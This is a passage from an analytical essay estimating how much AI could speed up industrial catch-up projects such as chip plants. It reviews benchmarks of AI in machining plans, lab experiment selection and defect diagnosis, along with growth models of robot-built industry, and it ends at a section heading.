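Luck can also make a project fast. It may have helped Samsung, which picked a better memory-cell design than Toshiba and NEC. If a project has to make three such choices, each with even odds, and every wrong one delays it by a year, then one project in eight will get all three right, and the average delay will be 18 months. The lucky project takes only as long as it would have if its managers had known the answers from the start. A well-managed follower that doesn't know them should expect to take longer,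 because it has to learn which choices are right, not because its institutions are weak.

### Choosing the start date and the product

Even an honest list of successes and failures depends on the start date chosen for each project. Historians can date a success from the decision that led to it because they know which decision that was. If the French prime ministers who tried to reverse the 1954 decision to develop nuclear weapons had succeeded, France might appear in the data as a country that only explored the idea, like Sweden or Switzerland.

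Failures have no such obvious starting point. Ajaokuta has taken 68 years counting from the first idea, 55 from the appointment of its technical team, 50 from the contract and 47 from the start of construction. For successful firms, the count often starts late. Samsung's 20 months are counted from February 1983, which leaves out the years in which it learned to make simpler semiconductors.

The choice of start date affects the nuclear estimate less. Counting from 1942, when Stalin's first small programme began, rather than from 1945 would lengthen the Soviet project from four years to seven. The median among the successes would rise from 7.5 years to eight, and the Kaplan–Meier median would stay at 15.

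The choice of product matters more. Chinese toolmakers seem to catch up quickly if judged by their machines for etching and polishing wafers, but slowly if judged only by lithography. Followers also choose which products to attempt, and they don't always base that choice on what they expect to be able to make. When an employee asked one of HSMC's founders why he wanted to fly before he could walk, the founder replied that a company making older 65-nanometre chips would be worth only 8 billion yuan, and one making 14-nanometre chips 120 billion.

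This kind of selection can also make catching up look slower. Sweden and Switzerland had strong industries and capable scientists, and might have built a bomb quickly if they had decided to. They stopped at the exploratory stage, so they are not among Hymans's 17 projects, which include Libya's 33-year project.

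## How far AI could shorten understanding and learning in production

In the best recent tests, AI needed roughly half as many trials as an ordinary optimization program to reach a target. Most tests of this kind ran in simulators or on simple tasks, and none followed a factory through its production ramp-up. Some forecasters expect a far more capable AI to learn ten times as much as people do from each trial, while sceptics think know-how comes only from direct experience of production. The speed of learning matters less for a project that also has to wait for construction and permits.

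### Reading a design and working out how to make it

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) tested whether AI could work out the manufacturing steps that a drawing leaves out. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had also machined rocket-engine parts, asked the leading models of April 2025 to plan how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. Every model failed, although most machinists would consider the job routine.

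Most of the models could not describe the part. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans would not have worked. It usually proposed clamping the part by the end that needed a hole, so the clamp would block the drill. It also overlooked that a rod more than ten times as long as it is wide will bend or vibrate under the cutting tool. One remedy is to start with a much thicker bar and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so the uncut metal supports the section being cut. Machinists learn this technique from mentors, and it contradicts the usual guidelines.

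A later test found some progress. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer who signs as Andy asked newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to plan how to make two parts on a lathe from drawings. Each plan had to pass 30 to 50 checks, nearly all of which mattered because one forgotten step usually spoils later ones. The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one. Asking them to review their own plans did not raise their scores.

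The two tests used different parts and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the models improved. Both also predate the models of late 2026, and in neither test could a model cut metal and see what went wrong. So they are weak evidence about what AI can plan today, but better evidence about what is missing from its training data. Karvonen blames the errors on details that machinists never write down, but Andy suspects that machine shops have a lot of useful data on old hard drives, which store drawings together with the code used to cut the parts.

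If so, established manufacturers could train better models than a newcomer. TSMC is already combining its manufacturing expertise with AI agents in a kit to speed up chip development (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*). The kit should help TSMC's customers design chips, but it won't necessarily help a rival run a plant.

### Simulating before building

AI can also run simulations that used to need a specialist. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that carries out complex materials simulations from start to finish.

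But a material that works in a simulation may be impossible to make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models used computation to search for new insulators that could carry heat out of stacked chips. Each model found an average of between 1.3 and 4 materials per run. Only one material, found by GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible route to synthesis. The company is trying to make the materials in its laboratory, which is the only way to check the simulations.

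Simulating a production line is harder still, because the simulator has to match particular machines. Engineers tune it with measurements from those machines, which a follower does not have until it has built its plant.

### Choosing the next experiment

Chip engineers compared people with algorithms before language models could do this work. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment. Players had to find a recipe, a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, for etching a deep, narrow hole. A simulator that Lam had calibrated with existing data returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch, based on real costs.

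The algorithms used *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. The best of six engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms working alone, with no initial knowledge of etching, beat that in only 13 of 300 runs. The cheapest method was for the best engineer to make the first rough improvements and then hand over to an algorithm, which brought the median cost down to $52,000. Experience made a similar difference, since senior engineers spent roughly half what junior ones did for the same progress.

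Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time, because the engineers tested four recipes per batch on average, while the algorithms tested one. At four recipes per batch, an engineer can run 21 batches for $105,000. If the engineer instead runs four such batches for $20,000 and the algorithm then runs 16 batches of one recipe for $32,000, the total is 20 batches for $52,000. If every batch takes a week, the cheaper method saves only a week.

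Language models bring some of the knowledge that those algorithms lacked. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tune a simulated process that builds a thin film almost one layer of atoms at a time. The agents had to find how long to expose the surface to each of two gases. They averaged between 5 and 26 experiments, depending on the process and the starting guess, and reported success in all but one run. But they sometimes stopped too early. When GPT-5's starting guess for a slow process was far too short, its final settings gave only 86% of full growth on average.

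*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Bayesian optimization with an agent built on Claude Opus 5 in experiments on real liquids. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed. The optimizer or the agent then chose the next mixture to try to match a target. The table shows how many mixtures each needed.

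| Target | Bayesian optimization | Claude Opus 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The researchers described the task to the agent only as inputs *x* and outputs *y*, without saying that it involved mixing dyes. The agent's advantage came from a general method of testing an equal mixture and the four pure liquids first, then fitting several kinds of curve to the results. The Bayesian program began with 12 random mixtures, and by the time it had finished them the agent had matched two of the three targets. A program with better starting mixtures might have done much better. The researchers also ran each method only once per target, and mixing four liquids is far simpler than making a chip.

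Neither of these newer tests included human engineers, whom a follower would otherwise employ. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests of laboratories in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The median reported saving was sixfold, but mostly compared with choosing experiments at random. The gap was smaller in comparisons with people. In a simulated task with one variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10. In a chemistry task with ten variables, 50 chemists got 15% higher yields than the algorithm in the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth.

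### What thousands of parallel trials can do

An automated laboratory can also save time by running many trials at once. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply without growing living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, which took six months according to R&D World. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the previous lowest cost by 40%.

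Each round covered about 6,000 mixtures, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of testing widely than for how much GPT-5 learned from each test. A chip plant can't easily copy the approach. At the $1,000 per recipe in Lam's game, 36,000 trials would cost $36 million before batch costs, just to develop one of the many steps in making a chip.

OpenAI notes that the laboratory still needed people to oversee the improvement of protocols and the handling of reagents. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes the same division of work at laboratories that run around the clock. Human knowledge can also improve the choice of experiments. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a project in which a robotic system tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and chemists then edited the rules that the software had learned from the data.

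Mistakes do more harm in a laboratory than on a computer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. In a chip plant, where one machine can hold up the whole line, managers would have good reason to check an AI's instructions before carrying them out, and each check would use up some of the time the AI saved.

### Diagnosing defects

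During a production ramp, engineers have to choose settings and also work out why a product fails, and the cause may be something nobody thought to vary.

*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work in lithography. Light blurs small shapes, so engineers distort the mask pattern to make the printed shape come out right. They look for the places where the printed edge is furthest from its target, then write a rule to correct similar places. A correction in one place can cause an error in another, and a set of rules can grow to thousands of lines.

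The researchers gave this job to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small language model. The agent could read manuals, examine the layout, change the rules and keep notes on what it learned from each trial. They tested it on 20 small layouts, with ten runs of a commercial simulation tool for each. The largest error in each layout fell from 20.2 to 10.5 nanometres on average. Bayesian optimization reduced it only to 19.8, partly because it could adjust existing settings but not write new rules.

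A simpler agent that used the same language model, and could edit the rules in the same way, reduced the error only to 18.4 nanometres. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the researchers organized the work, with better diagnosis and better records of earlier trials. A follower could adopt such methods without having the most capable model. But these results come from a simulator, not from printed wafers. The simulator used the same process model throughout, while real machines drift and shed particles.

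Much of the published work on applying AI to real wafers is still at the proposal stage. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review of flaws in the light-sensitive films used for EUV printing, outlines a system in which AI would track slow changes in the process and suggest corrections. Chipmakers may already use better systems that they haven't published, since they have little reason to reveal how they raise their yields.

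A design can't be called understood until the finished product works. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up trying to catch up in chipmaking, has made working transistors for 2-nanometre chips but reportedly struggles to combine them into working memory cells (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It may miss its 2027 date for mass production. An AI might suggest likely causes of the problem within minutes, but Rapidus would still have to process more wafers to find out which one was right.

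### Guiding human hands

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with complex laboratory biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks without a teacher. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

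The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells fell just short of significance.

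So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

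The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The 2025 models it tested often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles may be harder to remove. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows a hand movement better than text does. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. A better model might therefore help a great deal with planning and much less with technique, unless it can also watch people work and correct them. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the result was due to the 2025 models.

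Another option is to let the AI control a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a simulated robot arm with kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each movement themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate program already trained to control the arm, though that program usually did even better alone.

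Chip plants may need less manual work anyway. Uko (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* that the three companies are working on a common robot-charging standard as chipmakers move towards unmanned plants. In such a plant, manual skills would matter mostly for installation and repairs.

### How much a better mind could learn from each trial

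Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion, has guessed, from intuition, that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each unit produced.

The invented chip plant from earlier illustrates the effect on a ramp. It needs seven three-month learning cycles to remove 90% of its defects. We assume that learning twice as much means achieving in one cycle what now takes two.

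| Learning per cycle | Defects removed per cycle | Cycles needed | Length of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 30% | 7 | 21 months |
| Twice as much | 51% | 4 | 12 months |
| Four times as much | 76% | 2 | 6 months |
| Ten times as much | 97% | 1 | 3 months |

With tenfold learning, the engineers would have to get almost everything right on the first attempt. The ramp would take one-seventh as long, rather than one-tenth, because the plant has to run at least one full cycle.

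The tests so far mostly suggest a factor of about two or less, though on one of the dye targets the agent was more than four times as fast as the Bayesian program. There are two reasons to expect larger gains. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage over simple methods tends to grow with the number of variables, and a chip process has many. Berman and colleagues found that on some simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, successive models did about equally well on the first try, but the newer ones improved much more on later tries. This is direct evidence, though only from simulation, that newer models learn more from each attempt.

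Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI can't become good at most tasks without practising them in the real world. Most kinds of work are much written about but little recorded, and even an AI that learns very efficiently from data can't learn where there are none. Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because an AI that hasn't mastered a task can't tell whether success in a simulator is real. The failures of AI agents on building tasks give Reed's argument some support. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on some of the strongest models of March 2026 failed its hard tasks, and suggests that the main reason was poor exploration.

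Reed mainly argues against the idea that an AI could become superhuman at almost everything inside a data centre. A plant in its ramp differs because it produces wafers, measurements and scrap every day that an AI could learn from. Reed's argument implies that an AI couldn't skip the ramp, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would need seven cycles or two. Davidson's guess also assumes that there are experiments to learn from, so the two views conflict less than they appear to.

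Statistics limit what anyone can learn from a given set of results. Suppose a change to a machine cuts a fault from one chip in 1,000 to one in 2,000. In a batch of 1,000 chips, engineers should expect an average of 1 faulty chip without the change and 0.5 with it, and however intelligent they are, they can't tell these apart by counting faults. In a batch of 20,000, the expected numbers are 20 and 10, which is usually enough to see a difference. The Claude agent in the dye experiment met a similar limit. After concluding that the remaining error was measurement noise, it used simulations to plan better samples, but the error did not fall.

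But a good engineer also investigates the causes of individual failures. If a microscope finds a speck of steel on a faulty chip, the engineer can look for the machine with worn steel parts, so one speck may be more useful than thousands of pass-or-fail results. Much of the benefit of more intelligent AI would probably come from deciding what to measure and connecting the result with what other people already know. The size of that benefit depends on how often plants wait because nobody has thought of the right cause, and how often they wait because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

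### What data would decide it

The best evidence would come from a company with several similar production lines. It could randomly assign new process problems to engineers working as usual or to teams led by AI. Both groups would have the same machines and the same limit on how many wafers they could process at once. The company would record how many learning cycles and weeks each team took to reach a set yield, and which teams never reached it. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of AI models would show whether any advantage from AI was growing.

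Cost records could also show whether AI would give a one-time gain or make costs keep falling faster as production grows. Davidson expects a one-time gain, after which costs would follow Wright's law at the usual rate. Others think a superintelligence might have a permanently steeper learning curve. It might improve on human methods the way modern engineers improve on builders without physics. Those builders might need many failures to make a rope bridge that holds, while engineers can calculate the load and get it right the first time.

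The table below extends the earlier example, in which costs start at $100 and fall 20% with each doubling. The third column assumes ten times as much learning per unit. The last column assumes that costs fall 25% with each doubling.

| Units made | Usual cost | Tenfold learning | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.80 | $5.20 | $5.70 |
| 10,000 | $5.20 | $2.50 | $2.20 |
| 100,000 | $2.50 | $1.20 | $0.80 |

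The two kinds of gain look almost the same at 1,000 units and become easy to tell apart only after output has grown a hundredfold. Early results from an AI-run factory could therefore show that it learns faster without showing how long its advantage will keep growing. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of learning from those of new machinery, which earlier studies of the Liberty ships failed to do.

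### Four and a half years left

The eight-year example has two years each for understanding, construction, the ramp and institutional waits. If AI makes understanding 100 times faster and the ramp 4 times faster, the project takes:

**2/100 + 2 + 2/4 + 2 = 4.52 years**

The hundredfold figure is an assumption, but the earlier calculation showed that its exact size hardly matters. The fourfold figure matters more and is less certain. It is above most of the measured results and well below Davidson's guess. The project would take 5.02 years if the ramp became only twice as fast, and 4.22 years if it became ten times as fast. Going from twofold to fourfold saves six months, and going from fourfold to tenfold saves less than four more months.

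Speeding up a production ramp fourfold also requires more than quick thinking. If half of the ramp is spent waiting for someone to work out the next change, removing that wait only doubles its speed. The rest of the speedup has to come from fewer or shorter cycles. A firm whose main trouble is its production line has more to gain. Better advice might have saved Hyundai years of work on faulty designs and poor yields.

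## How far AI could shorten construction, supply and approval

Nobody has timed an AI-run construction project against an ordinary one, so estimates of the saving come from models and from comparing human builders. In the boldest models, a robot economy doubles its output about once a year. Plants of known kinds would then multiply very quickly, but the doubling time doesn't measure how long a follower needs to master a product it has never made. For a single plant, AI might halve construction time. The eight-year example would then take about three and a half years, with more than half of that spent on institutional steps.

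### Three situations

How much time AI saves depends on what it has to work with.

| Situation | What AI could shorten | What the project would still wait for |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Planning, ordering, mistakes on site, the ramp | Human crews and suppliers' delivery dates |
| AI runs robots in existing industry | All of that, plus the building work | A small stock of robots and suppliers' delivery dates |
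| An industry builds its own robots and plants | All of that, plus queues for machines and materials | Several years of growth first |

In all three, somebody still has to approve the plant.

### AI directing human workers

Tom Davidson and his co-author Hadshar, in their 2025 essay for Forethought, imagine manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones. An AI follows the work and gives each person advice on the spot. It also looks for improvements to whole factories and adjusts the plans of many crews as they go. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, from three factors:

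- Better workers give a factor of about 2, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Better organizations give about 3, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- A larger workforce gives about 2, as people whose desk jobs AI has taken over move into manual work.

These multiply to 12, which they round down to ten. They call the essay a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

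Davidson and Hadshar's factor for organizations looks too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his article, Binder uses official American statistics to show that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He estimates that AI could close only about a third of the spread, since the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. That is a gain of well under 20%, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's 200%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but with Binder's the total would be nearer fivefold than tenfold.

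Construction output can also grow without each plant being finished sooner. Doubling the workforce lets a country build twice as many plants, but only a limited number of people can work on one site. In VerWey's data, very large chip plants took about as long to build as ordinary ones. A tenfold gain in output could therefore mean building ten plants in the two years it now takes to build one.

The difference in speed between human crews is a better guide to how much time AI could save on one plant. According to Exyte, Taiwanese crews need 13 months for construction that takes American crews 24. An AI that brought American crews up to the Taiwanese pace would almost double their speed, but it might help Taiwanese crews much less.

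### AI running robots in existing industry

An AI using robots could build factories faster than the best human crews. In the first part of his series, Binder puts the best current practice for large industrial plants at about six months, while most factories take one to two years. He thinks robot crews working day and night could cut construction to three to six months. No such crew has built a factory yet, so his estimate is a judgement about what is possible.

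The estimate covers the building but not the machines that go into it. Specialized equipment can take over a year to arrive, and the building is no use without it. Often most of that time is spent waiting for the manufacturer to start on the order. Binder notes that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, but that buyers wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. Robots on the building site wouldn't shorten this wait. They could help if they worked in the transformer factory, but there would be few of them at first, partly because of the shortage of reducers.

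Other waits don't depend on labour. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a wafer for an advanced chip takes around 90 days to pass through a plant. Better scheduling could shorten the queues between machines, which take up some of those 90 days. Binder assumes AI would cut production times like this one to a third, but he treats hardening and curing as limits that intelligence can't remove.

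### An industry that builds its own robots and plants

If robots made the transformers, more robots and the factories for both, the queues would shrink. The speed would depend on how fast such an industry could copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long industry run by AI would take to double. The first starts from American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate it would take two years to reproduce itself, and they think AI management could cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would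 replace the engineers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost. The appendix containing these estimates later gives the likely doubling time as "a few years", so the one-year figure is not firm.

Binder used much more detailed data from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

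An invented economy with a single industry shows how the method works. Its plants are worth $100 million and make $95 million of machinery a year. Of that, $30 million goes on materials and energy and $10 million replaces what wears out, which leaves $55 million for new plants. Today nobody would build them all, because there would be no workers to run them. If robots can do the work, the industry can reinvest everything and grow by 55% a year:

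**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ 0.55 = 1.3 years**

New plants don't produce anything until somebody has finished them. If output becomes working capital only after a delay of *L* years, the growth rate *g* falls to the value that satisfies

**g = 0.55 × e^(−g × L)**

Lengthening the delay from six months to two years lowers growth from 44% to 30% and raises the doubling time from 1.6 to 2.3 years. So quadrupling the delay lengthens the doubling time by less than half.

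Binder solved the same problem for all the industries at once, looking for the mix that can grow fastest. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times and adds one complication per row. Plants that run around the clock still stop for maintenance.

| Complication added | Years to double, plants working as now | Years to double, plants working around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
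| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining costs more, and clean energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes 1 month and buildings 6 months to become useful | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The six months for buildings is less optimistic than it looks, because it corresponds to a building that takes a year to construct. Builders use up materials gradually, so Binder counts the average wait as half the construction time.

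The costs of AI are uncertain but matter less than one might expect. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot body. If robots and computing both cost ten times his central estimates, the time in the second row rises to 2.1 years if plants keep their current hours and 1.5 years if they run around the clock. The tables can't be used to test the largest assumption, which is that AI can already do every job in these industries.

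They also describe an economy that has already reorganized itself for growth, which today's economy has not done. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, but 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. In the second part of the series, he models this reorganization, using energy output as the best single measure of the whole economy. With construction delays and realistic saving, the first doubling takes four to five years. In one typical case, it takes 4.3 years and the second doubling takes another 2.3.

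Growth could be faster if industries also changed their methods. Binder points out that a 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton. Such a mill is a poor choice when workers are expensive, but it might be a good one if cheap robots did the work. His central estimate for the eventual doubling time, which allows for such changes, is four to eight months. A follower in steel might therefore choose a simpler plant that it could build sooner. A follower in advanced chips doesn't have that option, because there is no older, simpler way to make them.

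### Why fast growth is not fast catch-up

An input-output table lists the inputs for things that industries already make. When the machinery industry doubles, it builds more plants of a kind that people have run for years, so the mistakes have already been found. A country that is catching up has to make something it has never made before. China's lithography engineers, for example, don't yet know how to make a good enough mirror, and doubling China's output of steel, cement and electricity would not give them one.

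The two questions do overlap. A country with abundant plants and machines could try ten ways of polishing a mirror at once and lose little time if five of them failed. Robots could also build the special equipment for each trial. That would shorten the physical part of the delay and perhaps reduce the number of learning cycles that must happen one after another, but the time saved depends on the product and can't be worked out from a doubling time for the whole economy.

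Epoch AI proposed in July 2026 that researchers take one technology at a time when estimating how much AI could speed up development. They would first define the technology concretely, then state what the AI can do, how many copies are running and what machines they control, and from that estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI could name only one public example, Binder's analysis of a minimal solar power system. He found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double such a system within weeks.

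Epoch AI gives two counterexamples to the claim that engineering forecasts of this kind never work. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples because they succeeded. Both men also showed only that something was possible, and forecasting how long it will take is harder.

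Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI answers that researchers can model what a billion AIs could do if they were only as good as top human experts. If those AIs could build something in a few years, smarter ones could too.

Epoch AI had in mind machines such as self-replicating space probes. Catch-up should be easier to study, because the product exists and the leader's own history provides a starting timetable. For an EUV mirror, a researcher would need to know how many attempts the German maker made, how long each took, how many could have run at the same time, and what the engineers learned from each. Firms have mostly kept such records private.

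### Whether chip plants would hold everything up

Chips are the most commonly proposed bottleneck. Robots need them, and making the most advanced chips requires machines from a single company, whose suppliers take months to make each part. Even a major upgrade of an existing chip plant takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that chip production will have the longest lag of the feedback loops through which AI could improve itself.

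In a comment on Binder's first part, a reader argued that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year with current technology could be hard, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by starting more plants at once. He added that he had not studied the matter in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden in one of his broader categories.

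His reply applies better to the economy as a whole than to a single follower. Suppose every chip plant takes two years to build. An industry with ten plants can start thirty more today and have forty in two years, doubling the number each year, but each of the thirty owners still waits two years. The plan also fails if the lithography maker can equip only five of the new plants. Another reader suggested that older types of chips would be much easier to scale up, which would help if robots can run on them.

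### Slow adoption and weak links

Some economists and computer scientists doubt that AI will transform industry quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their case, the large economic effects will take decades because people can change only so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which paid off slowly because owners had to rearrange their plants around electric motors.

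Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Slow adoption also matters less for catch-up, because Narayanan and Kapoor are describing the average firm and a catch-up project needs only one firm that adopts AI quickly. A firm building a new plant has no old layout to rearrange and could organize the plant around AI from the start. It would still depend on suppliers, inspectors and grid operators who might be slower to change.

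The economist Charles Jones gives a different reason for slow growth, which he calls weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, since someone still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%.

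The mathematics is close to that of the eight-year example. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that tasks substitute poorly for one another, so that a shortage of one limits the whole. They measure this with an elasticity below one. If it is exactly one half and all tasks count equally, total output *Y* depends on the outputs of the separate tasks as follows:

**1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ**

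If *Y₁* is the number of times a year a firm could complete the first stage of a project, then that stage takes 1/*Y₁* years, and the formula adds up the times for all the stages.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come much earlier than they allow, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario.

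Much of the dispute is about when machines will be able to do the last few tasks, not about what would happen afterwards. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theoretical work and concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

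Binder argues that even if one task in 20 resists automation, output can grow 20-fold before workers run short, because everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to that one. This is a good answer about total output but a poor one about a single project, where the remaining task may lie on the critical path. If a plant can't open until an inspector has watched a boiler run for a month, adding inspectors won't let it open sooner.

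### Permission, law and rivalry

AI could reduce some institutional waits. It could write permit applications, check a design against the building code and answer a regulator's questions overnight. In a hypothetical case, approval takes 14 months: five to prepare the documents, three for officials to read them, and six for public notice and appeals. If AI cuts the first two steps to a month each, approval takes eight months. The six months for notice and appeals remain because they give other people time to object, and those people will also have AI to help write their objections.

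Better management might save more time, though much of the gain would be recorded as faster construction. An AI could have recommended surveying Ajaokuta's iron ore before anyone chose the site, and it could have trained workers to install TSMC's machines in Arizona. It would help less with a ruler like Hussein Kamel. An AI would have had no reason to hide its true estimate from him, but he could still have set an impossible deadline.

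Binder's fastest construction times exclude regulatory time because he assumes that advanced AI eliminates it entirely. That is reasonable for estimating what is physically possible, but it is not a forecast. In his article he accepts that regulation will slow things down and argues that competition will prevent it from stopping them. A state that bans the robots would lose the business to its neighbour, and a country two years ahead in an economy that doubles annually would have four times the production of its rival.

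Rivalry can also cause delays, however. A government that fears falling behind may approve plants at home in weeks, but the same fear makes it refuse to sell machines to its rivals. China's chipmakers have their own government's support, but the Dutch ban on selling them EUV machines has probably delayed them far more than any Chinese permit has.

### Three and a half years left

The eight-year example stood at 4.52 years, after AI had made understanding 100 times faster and the ramp four times faster. If construction also becomes twice as fast, the project takes:

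**2/100 + 2/2 + 2/4 + 2 = 3.52 years**

Two of those years are institutional. Building twice as fast doesn't require robots, since Exyte's Taiwanese crews are already roughly twice as fast as its American ones. Building four times as fast is closer to what Binder expects from robot crews, if the machines arrive on time. The table varies both assumptions and keeps the other two stages as they are.

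| Construction | Institutional waits of 4 years | 2 years | 1 year | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 6.52 | 4.52 | 3.52 | 2.52 |
| Twice as fast | 5.52 | 3.52 | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| Four times as fast | 5.02 | 3.02 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| Ten times as fast | 4.72 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 0.72 |

The four-year column is included because AI could make institutions slower, for instance if voters or regulators demand special scrutiny of plants that machines run. With a four-year wait, a project built at ten times the present speed would still take longer than one built at the present speed with a two-year wait.

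Once construction is twice as fast, halving the institutional waits saves a full year, while doubling the speed of construction again saves only six months. This result depends on the example's equal split between construction and institutional waits. For a project with four years of construction and no permits to wait for, speeding up construction again would save more time.

### With a state's backing, or in hiding

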